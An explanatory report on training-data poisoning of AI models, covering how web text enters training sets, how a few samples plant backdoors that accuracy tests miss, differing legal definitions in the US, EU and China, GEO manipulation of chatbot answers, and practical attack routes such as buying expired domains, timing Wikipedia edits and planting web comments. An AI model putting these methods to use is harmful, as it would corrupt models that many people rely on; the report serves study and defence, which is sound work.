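# Training-data poisoning: how it is defined, screened for and regulated

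## How training data is gathered and what poisoning does to a model

Training-data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of an AI model's training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. The attacker may add, alter or remove samples. Tampering with the model itself, or with a pre-trained part that somebody else will build on, is a separate problem called model poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces data poisoning to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers showed in 2008 that it worked on spam filters, and around 2016 attackers tried it on Gmail, sending millions of emails to mistrain its filter so that other malicious mail would get through.

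A spam filter is trained on email, while a large language model is trained first on a large part of the public web, where anyone can publish, and then on several smaller collections.

### From a web page to a training set

Web pages reach a language model through a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many also use the archives of a foundation called Common Crawl, which anyone can download. Its archive for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that an earlier crawl of similar size covered 40.8 million hosts and included 479 million addresses, more than a fifth of the crawl, that no previous crawl had visited.

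The archive keeps a raw copy of each page, as the server sent it, and a separate plain-text copy. The compressed raw files for June take up 82.68 tebibytes and the compressed plain text takes up 5.69 tebibytes, because most of what a server sends is markup and code.

Few developers publish what happens next in any detail, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for nearly every step. The developers began with 104 Common Crawl archives containing 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed pages that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, or were not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies cut the pool to 12.8 billion. Deleting near-copies, such as the same article under a different site's header, cut it to 9.8 billion, and a final pass for repeated passages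 left 9.7 billion. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, in which removing exact copies alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

The Olmo team then used classifiers to sort the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality. Pages in the lowest tiers could drop out, while those in the highest could appear in the training data up to seven times. The bicycle notes have a fair chance of being included if they are in English, original and decently written. None of these steps tests whether a page is true or why somebody wrote it, so a well-written page with a hidden purpose could in principle be one that the model trains on repeatedly.

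The remaining text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

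### Fine-tuning, feedback and retrieval

A pretrained model continues text, and it needs further training, called fine-tuning, to answer questions. Fine-tuning uses a smaller dataset that the developer has chosen, so each sample has more influence on the model. In the Olmo 3 recipe, the model learns first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and then through reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards outputs that score well. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that developers often get fine-tuning data from external contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

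Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, licensed collections, AI-generated text and other sources. According to the summary, users' chats may also enter training if they send feedback, such as through the thumbs buttons, or otherwise agree to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions paid crowd workers who select preferred answers and try to provoke bad ones.

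Retrieval differs from all of these because it does not change the model's weights. When someone asks a question, the system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. If the bicycle page contains a false claim about brake cables and a search returns it, the answer may well be wrong, but the error lasts only as long as the search keeps returning the page. By contrast, correcting or deleting the page does not change a model that has already learned from it in training.

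### Why a few consistent samples can teach a rule

Training reinforces any regularity that improves prediction. A handful of poisoned sentences has little effect on what a model learns about a common word such as "bank", which appears in many other contexts, but may be the only evidence it gets about a rare word.

A hypothetical spam filter learns from 1,000 messages, of which people marked 500 as spam and 500 as legitimate. Each word's score is the number of spam messages containing it plus one, divided by the number of legitimate messages containing it plus one. To judge a new message, the filter multiplies the scores of its words and sends the message to the spam folder if the result is above 1. If "prize" occurs in 119 spam messages and 29 legitimate ones, its score is 120/30, or 4. A message that contains "prize" and otherwise only words that score 1 therefore goes to the spam folder.

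Now an attacker adds five messages labeled "legitimate", each containing "prize" and a made-up word, "quillfern". The score of "prize" hardly changes, at 120/35, or about 3.4. But "quillfern", which occurs nowhere else, scores 1/6. A prize message that includes "quillfern" scores about 0.57 and reaches the inbox, while the same message without it still scores 3.4 and is blocked.

In this filter, *n* poisoned messages divide the score of any mail containing the made-up word by *n* + 1. Mail that looks more like spam needs more of them, so a message whose other words multiply to 40 would need about forty. The number of clean messages does not appear in the formula, so "quillfern" would still score 1/6 with a million clean messages instead of a thousand. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* reports that the amount of clean data also makes little difference to the number of poisoned samples needed for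 language models, although they are far more complicated.

Training a neural network has to divide the credit for an outcome among all the features present, and as a result, adding clean data can make a poison stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits. Their poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The training set also held correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network labelled only 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the rate rose to 60.5%, and the network almost never labelled images without the patch as 7.

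Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression as a possible explanation for why the network can tie the behaviour to the patch only if it has also been trained on samples without one. Let the output be *a* × task + *b* × trigger, where "task" stands for the ordinary content of a sample and "trigger" for the patch, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. In the poisoned samples both are present and the target is 1, so any *a* and *b* that add up to 1 will fit. Training tends to keep weights small, which in their account puts most of that total on *a*. Clean samples have task 1, trigger 0 and target 0, so they push *a* towards zero, and *b* must rise towards 1 to fit the poisoned samples.

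### What the attacker is after

The crudest poisoning attacks try to damage a model's overall performance. The NIST taxonomy calls these availability attacks. One early method was to send spam full of words from ordinary mail. Suppose that in the invented filter, "meeting" has appeared in 9 spam messages and 99 legitimate ones, which gives it a score of 0.1. After another 200 spam messages containing the word, its score is 2.1, and the filter starts to block real mail about meetings. People may then stop trusting the filter and switch it off, which lets the spam through.

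A second aim is to make a model give wrong results on a chosen subject without changing its other results. For example, an attacker might put a bakery's name in so many messages marked as spam that the spam filter blocks the bakery's own mail. An attacker might similarly make a language model give a false answer about a particular company or person. Everyone who asks about the subject gets the false answer, even if the question contains no special wording.

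The third is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as "quillfern". Researchers first built backdoors by poisoning in 2017, using a small patch on images as the trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists other triggers, including single tokens, whole sentences and styles of writing. A backdoor usually requires more from the attacker than the other two aims do, because someone has to put the trigger into the input later. With language models, the distinction between backdoors and targeted poisoning is less clear. Vassilev and colleagues count it as targeted poisoning when a model gives bad answers to any query containing a chosen word, but if that word is a company's name, it is both the subject being targeted and a trigger.

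Poisoned examples can have wrong or correct labels. The five "quillfern" messages were spam with a false label, which *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) calls a dirty-label attack. Someone who read them carefully would see the mistake. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct, so a careful reader would find no labelling mistake. For example, the attacker could publish a real gardening newsletter, which subscribers want and mark as legitimate, and print "quillfern" at the foot of every issue. After five issues, the word would score 1/6, as before.

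Attackers use clean-label poisoning when someone else labels the data. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus software labels it. Vassilev and colleagues report that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples, but still consider them the more realistic threat. Web text used for pretraining has no separate labels, because the next token serves as the label. The closest equivalent to a mislabelled example is a passage that continues in a false or senseless way, while clean-label poison most resembles a passage in which every sentence is unobjectionable.

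### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

The usual check on a trained model is its accuracy on new, ordinary examples. This is good at catching general damage, which lowers accuracy, but it misses backdoors because ordinary examples do not contain the trigger. If the poisoned spam filter is tested on 10,000 new messages and none of them includes "quillfern", the hidden rule is never activated.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes an experiment with a small language model. The researchers trained it to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the examples, they put a short trigger phrase before the question and changed the target so that the model would agree with the user. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary questions the model gets right, stays at about 0.88 with a stealthy backdoor. Attack success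 rate, the share of prompts with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants, is close to 1.00 when the backdoor works. A tester who did not know the phrase would have to guess it to set off the backdoor.

Poisoning may have little effect on a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates the effect for a model small enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that sorts points from two overlapping clouds. The attacker takes a fraction π of one cloud, shifts those points by a fixed amount (the trigger) and gives them the other cloud's label. Accuracy on clean points then changes only by a term of order π², because the poison moves the neuron's output towards the correct side for one class and away from it for the other, and to a first approximation the gains and losses cancel. If π is 1%, π²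 is one in ten thousand, and a change of about that size would be very hard to notice. Experiments on small image datasets supported the theory, though a language model is much more complex than a single neuron.

### Recall and false positives

Since tests on the finished model can miss so much, developers also try to keep poison out beforehand. Screening is any check that decides whether data may enter a training set. Two figures measure how well a screen works. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean samples that it wrongly flags. Here are invented counts for a screen that examines 10,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned:

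| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned samples | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean samples | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All samples | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is 80/100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is 198/9,900, or 2%. Neither figure is much use without the other, because a screen that flagged everything would have perfect recall but would remove all the training data.

When poison is rare, most flagged samples can be clean even if the false-positive rate is low. In the table, 198 of the 278 flagged samples are clean, about 71%. In the Olmo 3 web pool, which has 9.7 billion documents, a 2% false-positive rate would mean discarding roughly 194 million clean ones. Recall can also be misleading, because it measures the share of poisoned samples caught, while the damage may depend on the number missed. This screen missed 20 poisoned samples, and five were enough to compromise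 the invented spam filter.

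## What counts as poisoning in research, standards and law

Calculating a screen's recall requires deciding which samples are poisoned, and there is no agreed rule for this. For example, a company might post a fake product review that a chatbot finds through a web search and repeats. China's internet regulator treats this as data poisoning. It is not data poisoning under the wording of the EU's AI Act, because the review did not alter the training data. However, a draft European standard written to help companies comply with the Act includes it in its definition of data poisoning.

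### Four official wordings

The US taxonomy from NIST, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers only attacks, leaving out design mistakes and other flaws that cause errors without an attacker. Its index has one half for predictive AI, which sorts or forecasts (a spam filter, for example), and another for generative AI, which produces text or images. Each half groups attacks by what they violate: availability (whether the system is usable), integrity (whether its output is right) or privacy, with a further group for supply-chain attacks.

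The generative half of the taxonomy lists data poisoning in general under both availability and integrity, targeted poisoning under integrity, and backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy, presumably because a backdoor can make a model leak information. The predictive half also has entries for clean-label poisoning and clean-label backdoors, so a sample can be poison in this taxonomy even if nothing in it is false. Both halves list model poisoning separately, in the supply-chain group. Text that somebody plants for a system to read while it is answering a question belongs to a different category, indirect prompt injection.

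The EU AI Act mentions data poisoning in Article 15(5), which covers the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to assess job applicants. The article requires measures, where appropriate, against attacks that try to manipulate the training data set ("data poisoning") or pre-trained components used in training ("model poisoning"). The Act's list of defined terms does not include data poisoning.

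An attempt is therefore enough, but it matters who makes it. Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised third parties", while Recital 76, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act, refers to "malicious third parties". Someone who publishes misleading text on their own website out of principle may not be malicious, though nobody authorised them to change a hiring system's output. A developer's own employees have some of the best opportunities to doctor the data, but they are hardly third parties.

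European standards bodies are writing a more detailed document, prEN 18282, to support Article 15(5). The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, went out for comment in May 2026 with a warning that it is not yet a European Standard. Its scope clause repeats the Act's phrase about the training data set. But its definition of a data poisoning attack, after mentioning data used to train the model, adds "including poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes". Inference means running the finished model. Read literally, the definition wrongly treats retrieved documents as a kind of training data, but the drafters evidently wanted to include them. A company following the definition would have to guard every document its system looks up, in addition to the training set covered by the scope clause.

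The drafters adapted the same definition from a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 27090, in which the attacker manipulates training data "to affect" the system's behaviour. They changed this to "affecting", which describes a result instead of an aim. Read strictly, the European wording would exclude poison that a filter removes before training, although the international wording would cover it. The drafters probably did not intend this, since elsewhere they define an attack as an attempt. They also add a note giving "data manipulation" as another name for the attack. The note defines that term as any processing of data other than moving it, which would include deleting duplicate web pages. The drafters took this meaning from a standard for measuring the size of software.

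China's version is more a list of offences than a definition. On 30 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, announced a four-month campaign against abuses of AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026), a summary of the official statement, lists data poisoning among the targets of the first phase. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action* gives a full English translation, in which "AI data poisoning" is the fourth of seven problems.

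The regulator uses that heading for people who tamper with training data, forge authoritative data or use GEO for malicious marketing. GEO, or generative engine optimisation, means publishing content designed for AI systems to repeat in their answers. The heading also covers people who promote or teach poisoning, or who sell tutorials and tools for it on e-commerce sites. It also includes AI services that fail to cross-check the sources they cite, warn users about them or link to them, even though these services haven't poisoned anything and may themselves be victims.

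The notice has a separate item for carelessness with training data, which includes illegal content, doubtful sourcing and gaps in coverage. It lists "malicious sample injection" under another item, on cyberattacks, so secretly adding doctored files to a company's training set could fall under two items.

The table compares the four texts on five questions. Where a text does not address a question directly, the answer is what its wording implies.

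| Question | NIST taxonomy | EU AI Act | Draft prEN 18282 | CAC notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must it be deliberate? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for people who poison; no for services that fail to check sources |
| Must it reach training? | Yes; retrieval has a separate category | It must at least be aimed at training data | Yes in the scope clause; no in the definition | No |
| Must the content be false? | No | No | No | Yes for forged data; no for tampering; unclear for "malicious" marketing |
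| Must the actor be an outsider? | No | Yes | No in the definition; yes in the stated aim | No |
| Must harm follow? | No | No, trying is enough | No, though the definition mentions an effect on behaviour | No; selling a tutorial is enough |

None of the four texts requires harm for something to count as poisoning. This makes sense for rules meant for prevention, because a backdoor may sit unused for years and a developer would still want to remove it. The texts differ in how they treat retrieval, truth and who the actor is.

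### The trade in AI recommendations

Retrieval became a public issue in China on 15 March 2026, when the annual consumer-rights gala, a live television broadcast, exposed the GEO trade. The programme's example was a nonexistent smart wristband called the Apollo-9, whose supposed features included quantum-entanglement sensors and a needle-free blood-glucose monitor. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that two mainstream AI models began recommending the wristband within hours after more than a dozen promotional articles about it went onto a platform called Liqing GEO. In Caixin Global's account, *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), an industry insider generated the articles with special software and the effect took days.

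Either way, the models almost certainly found the articles through search rather than training. Collecting and filtering new web text, training a model on it and releasing the result normally takes far longer than a few days.

Sellers' statements to reporters support this. In a transcript on the news site Huanqiu, a man who gave his name as Wang claimed that his firm had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any platform. He said the firm has to keep feeding the AI platforms articles because they change their algorithms every week. A claim stored in a model's weights would not need to be resupplied this way. Lü, in *治理AI“藏广告”,需要“内外兼修*, likewise describes GEO as built around retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and answers from them. Lü puts the Chinese market at more than 4.2 billion yuan in 2025. Underhill (2026),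 in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers*, describes research by the company Lasso Security in which manipulated web content influenced AI answers without changing the underlying models.

In reply to the broadcast, ByteDance told Cheng's newspaper that such systems had not affected its chatbot Doubao. Alibaba made a narrower claim, that the technique had not affected the core reasoning capability of its Qwen model. Alibaba's claim is probably true, but it doesn't help a shopper whose chatbot has recommended a wristband that doesn't exist.

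The Apollo-9 articles were therefore data poisoning for the CAC and under the definition in the draft European standard, but not in the American taxonomy or in the AI Act's sense. Article 15(5) of the Act would not normally apply anyway, since a shopping chatbot is not a high-risk system. Indirect prompt injection, the nearest alternative label, fits the articles badly because CEN-CENELEC defines it as embedding instructions in data that a system will later process, and an invented product review gives the system no instructions.

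A page can also move from one category to another as it gets older, because crawlers may collect it months later and pass it on for training. In Zhang and Wang's *数据攻防战里的矛与盾* (2026), Gao Yandong, a public-policy researcher in Zhejiang province, warns that models that train again on GEO content containing false data lose their neutrality, and a vicious circle begins. In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo, who leads an AI centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, describes a related problem as "synthetic consensus", in which pages that all derive from one source seem to confirm a claim independently, and later models retrieve, cite and learn from them.

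Neither Gao nor Lian gives a figure for how much GEO text gets that far, and it may not be a lot. Wang Sheng, who runs the copyright department of the *People's Daily* website, told Beijing Youth Daily that developers clean, classify and weight what they crawl, so a cheap promotional article may end up as noise. But most of that cleaning removes copies and bad writing, and sellers can now generate any number of articles that are neither copied nor badly written.

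### Does poison have to be false?

Companies have tried to influence search engines for decades, mostly legally, and it would be strange to call the same work an attack just because an AI system reads the results. Zhang Linghan, who heads the AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, made this point to Zhang and Wang. She said that techniques like GEO existed in the era of search engines and can be used lawfully, and that ordinary promotion of content is legitimate business. In her view, the law applies when somebody uses technical measures, such as manipulating information or data, to interfere with an AI system and produce false information.

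Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor who now works in legal public relations, has an even simpler test, which is whether there is any untrue information. False praise fails this test, including invented "top ten" rankings and recommendations by fake users, and so do made-up faults in a competitor's product. Beijing Youth Daily gives the example of an obscure liquor brand that published articles on small websites giving it, without any basis, a higher overall score than the famous brands Moutai and Wuliangye, and then appeared in several AI systems' top-ten lists.

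This works well as a rule for marketers. A bakery can publish its real prices and opening hours in a format that chatbots can easily process, and nobody should call that poisoning. Marketers call it "white hat" generative engine optimization (GEO).

But truth alone does not settle even the advertising cases. Gao gives the example of a drug company that structures its marketing material to look authoritative, so that an AI system recommends its medicine when someone asks what to take for an illness. Even if every sentence in the material were accurate, the user would be reading an advertisement without knowing it, and China's rules on internet advertising require advertisements to be recognisable as such. A chatbot blends everything into one paragraph, without the separate box that a conventional search page can use for paid results.

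Poisoning can also be hard to prove. Lian observes that a single article may look like ordinary promotion, and that an investigator has to read the whole batch to see that its writers were all working towards the same answer. A model's output also changes from day to day, so the investigator may be unable to reproduce the answer a user complained about.

The truth test works even less well for training data, because a fact-checker would pass every issue of the gardening newsletter that carried "quillfern", and any other clean-label sample. Such a sample is poison because of both the pattern it forms with the others and the reason somebody put it there.

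### The security ministry's warning

China's Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for counter-intelligence, published a warning on 21 April 2026, nine days before the CAC announced its campaign. The text in *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!* (Wang, 2026) defines data poisoning as injecting malicious data, disguised as normal samples, into a large model's training data to weaken the model and make it less accurate.

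The ministry's main example does not match this definition. It is people using GEO tools to mass-produce fictional product descriptions, fake reviews and malicious comparisons. These people have no reason to want a less accurate model, because their clients are paying for a recommendation that people will trust, and people trust it because the model is usually right. The ministry also says the false content can enter through training or retrieval, although its definition mentions only training.

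The warning also uses "model poisoning" to mean hidden instructions that someone embeds in a model's weights by fine-tuning it, adding a plug-in or tampering with an interface. The instructions stay inactive until a certain keyword or type of product comes up. They are a backdoor, which an attacker can also create by poisoning the training data, without touching the model. A company that relied on the warning might therefore check the models it downloads for backdoors but overlook its own training text.

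Beyond commerce, the ministry warns that hostile forces abroad could use GEO to spread political rumours, that poisoned public data could mislead government decisions, and that poisoning may even involve espionage. It gives no examples of any of these, and the commercial trade is much better documented.

The People's Daily commentary *治理“AI污染”要防管结合* (June 2026) makes the same shift from training to retrieval. It defines "AI poisoning" as mixing malicious or false data into training data, then blames GEO tools for making it cheap. Its recommendations include anomaly detection and adversarial training, in which developers expose a model to hostile examples as it learns. These could make a model more robust, but neither would remove a fake review that a search retrieves.

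### Pollution without an attacker

Pang Wenbo, who teaches AI at a vocational university in Beijing, gives students a simple example. If pictures of pears get into the apple folder by mistake, a model learning to tell apples from pears will confuse them. Pang told Zhang and Wang about a more serious version in medicine. A bright spot within an inflamed area on a CT scan may be a tumour or just more inflammation, and someone labelling the image can easily get it wrong. The training program can't distinguish a mistake from sabotage, because the same wrong label has the same effect on the model's weights in either case.

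The Chinese web contains a great deal of this kind of pollution. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Qingjie Zhang and colleagues looked for traces of it in OpenAI's models. They could not see the training data, so they examined the vocabulary, the full list of tokens that a model can use. A phrase usually gets its own token only if it was very common in the text the developers used to build the vocabulary. Over 23% of the Chinese tokens with more than two characters referred to pornography or online gambling. The researchers also estimated from the tokens that pages related to one Japanese adult-film actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's training data.

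This contamination is accidental only in the sense that the people who filled the web with gambling advertisements did not intend to change a language model. They posted the advertisements deliberately, to attract customers and rank well in search results. If poisoning has to be deliberate, the intention must be about the model, because otherwise any spam that ended up in training data would count as poisoning. In the CAC's scheme, this material belongs under the item on training-data security, not under poisoning.

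Intent has a practical consequence for developers, even though a filter that removes gambling spam will remove it regardless of why it was there. An attacker who wants to reach the model has much more reason than a spammer to rewrite a page to get past a training filter, so a filter's success against spam is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker.

### Artists and protesters

Some people poison training data openly and consider it justified. Nightshade, which Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, is a tool for artists who do not want AI companies to train image generators on their work. It makes changes to a picture that people hardly notice but that can teach a model a false association, so that a request for a dog may eventually produce something like a cat. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the pictures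 that the image generator Stable Diffusion SDXL made of a subject. They present Nightshade as a last resort against companies that ignore requests not to collect images. They aim to make training on unlicensed pictures so costly that paying the artists is the better option.

An artist who deliberately alters a picture so that training on it goes wrong is poisoning data on NIST's terms, and a good motive makes no difference. Whether this counts as poisoning under the AI Act is less clear, even leaving aside that Article 15(5) concerns only high-risk systems. The artist owns the picture, and the developer copies it into the training set. Calling the artist "unauthorised" is awkward when the developer had no authorisation to take the picture either, and "malicious" seems wrong for someone who would be content if the company left the picture alone.

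The best objection to Nightshade is that its harm is indiscriminate. If a model learns a corrupted concept of a dog, all its users get spoiled pictures of dogs, whether the developer took the other training images without asking or paid for every one. But the altered images don't affect a developer who never collects them, and artists have few other ways to enforce a refusal to let their work be used for training.

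The organisers of Poison Fountain state on their site that they want to damage machine intelligence because they agree with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that it threatens the human species. *The Register*, a technology news site, reported in January 2026 that the small anonymous group, some of whose members were said to work for large American AI companies, was inviting website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to faulty training data. Much of the data is computer code with subtle errors. The organisers think it is too late to stop the technology by other means because it has already spread around the world. They also took encouragement from research showing that a small number of documents can be enough to compromise a model.

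An artist who uses Nightshade is protecting particular pictures, and a company can avoid the poison by not training on them. Poison Fountain's organisers, however, want the models to get worse whatever companies do about licences.

If the poisoning works, it will harm many people who have no part in the dispute. A programmer may copy the faulty code into software for a hospital or a bank. The poisoning may also harm the wrong developers, because a large company can afford to test code before training on it, while a university group that downloads a public web archive often cannot. And a powerful system that has learned to write subtly wrong code would not reassure people who fear losing control of powerful AI. The protesters could reply that they want customers to lose trust in the product, since only that will make companies slow down. That might be true if the poison did serious damage,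 but the organisers have announced what they are doing, which gives developers a chance to find the source and block it.

Motive makes little difference to the person who screens the data, because a wrong line of code has the same effect on a model whether a protester, a competitor or a tired student wrote it. Motive does matter in law and when a company is deciding whom to negotiate with.

### What a broad definition gains and loses

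The case for the CAC's broad category is that it covers the manipulation people actually encounter. Under a narrow definition, an official acting against the sellers of the Apollo-9 articles would have to show that the articles had entered, or were meant to enter, a training set. Usually only the developer could check that, whereas anyone with a chatbot could see the false recommendation. The broad category also covers people who sell the tools, as well as services that give answers without showing their sources. It is easier for the public to use, too, because someone who complains about a fake wristband can hardly know whether the recommendation came from the model's weights or from a search. Officials in Jiangsu province opened a channel for reports of data poisoning and four other kinds of violation, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作*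 (2026).

An engineer correcting a false claim needs to know whether it came from retrieval or training. If it came through retrieval, the company can remove the page from its search index or rank the source lower, and the next answer may well be correct. If the model learned the claim in training, the developer has to work out which samples were responsible and then retrain the model, or at least correct it with further training, which may suppress the claim without erasing it.

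In its July statement, the Cyberspace Administration of China reports that DeepSeek has built anomaly detection into data collection and preprocessing to stop malicious samples from secretly manipulating its models. A check at that stage could keep fake articles out of the next training run, but it would not by itself prevent a chatbot from finding the same articles through live search.

DeepSeek has a different defence against that, which Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association described to Beijing Youth Daily as a ranking of sources. Government sites, central media and reports by authoritative institutions rank highest, licensed local and trade media serve as supporting evidence, and accounts without a news licence count as high-risk. This would probably have hindered the Apollo-9's promoters, although one GEO seller told the newspaper that the industry already pays for articles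 on licensed news sites because AI models give them more weight. The ranking would do little about a poisoned sample in a fine-tuning set that a contractor delivered directly to the developer.

Lian, who advised against putting all these phenomena "in the same basket", sorts the defences by layer. At the source, companies should audit where data comes from, identify who published it, track versions and quarantine anything unusual that crawlers collect. At retrieval, they should grade sources, give less weight to repetitive low-quality pages, look for conflicting evidence and scan for planted instructions. At the output stage, a question about medicine, money or public safety should not get a definite answer based on only one source, and some answers need a human reviewer.

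Because the term "data poisoning" covers all of these layers, it is hard to tell which ones a company has protected. A company that says "We screen for data poisoning" might filter pretraining text, rank news sites or scan for hidden instructions, and it could do any one of these well and neglect the others. Official figures are ambiguous in the same way. The July statement lists nine open-source datasets that the campaign took down for breaking the rules, so at least some of the cases involved training data. But it does not give the number of poisoning cases among those datasets or among the websites, accounts and posts in its other totals.

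## How poisoned material gets in and how much is needed

Few developers let outsiders change their training sets directly, so most attackers would have to leave their material where a developer will collect it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of papers had simply assumed an attacker could change the training data. They tested this assumption on real datasets and worked out what an attack would cost.

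### Expired addresses and copies of Wikipedia

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone training on one downloads the pictures from those addresses. If an address serves a new picture after the list comes out, later users get the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who made the list and the people who use it see different pictures.

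The simplest way to change the images a dataset links to is to buy the expired domains that hosted them. In ten datasets checked in 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01%, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets were generally more vulnerable, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released because some domains had expired during the almost one year it took to compile.

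To see whether this was enough to do damage, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. They left the captions alone, since a real attacker could not have changed them. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In another test, it made a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

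People were still downloading the old lists. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned the domains could have poisoned. Poison could also spread from one dataset to another, because several smaller collections consist almost entirely of images from a larger list. The publishers of six datasets have since added file fingerprints, which reveal when a picture has changed.

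Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time would probably never reach a training set. However, developers train on complete copies that Wikipedia publishes, not on the live site. In 2022 Wikipedia copied its English edition twice a month, starting on the 1st and the 20th, and went through the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. Since roughly a third of corrections took more than an hour, an attacker could have edited an article just before it was copied, with a fair chance that nobody would undo the edit in time.

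They estimated that this could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%, and the highest figure was 25.3%. In practice an attacker would have poisoned fewer, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. But an attacker would need far less than 6.5%. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3, but that is still more than six million articles, and 6.5% of them would be more than 400,000.

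Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already tried the domain trick. They searched two datasets for pictures that had changed after a domain got a new owner. They found a single case in one dataset, a speculator serving advertisements, and none in the other.

### Comments on other people's websites

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, and an attacker can add text to a page without owning it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would enter a training set. They replaced existing comments in saved Common Crawl pages with their own and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, so they posted nothing on real websites.

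Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Converting a page to plain text preserved 71.9% of the planted ones. Simple rules then kept 28.8% of the remaining pages, a language check kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% passed all three. Multiplying the stages gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the final collection would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible for automated software.

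This figure may be too high, because it includes pages that have no comments. Among pages that do, about 4% of the planted comments survived, so several thousand comments might be enough. However, many sites have defences against automated posting that a saved page does not show. The comments also averaged only 37.5 words, while the experiment that made the 250 figure well known used documents averaging 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments contain far less poison than 250 of those documents.

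Attackers can't use advertisements to get text into an archive like Common Crawl's, because the crawler saves each page before the advertisements load. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted factual claims survived. This is to be expected, because a good paraphrase preserves claims.

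### Paid workers and users

Contractors who write or label fine-tuning data have a more direct route, because the developer has asked for their work. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning through the web. It cites an experiment by Alexander Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a language model treat arbitrary phrases as negative.

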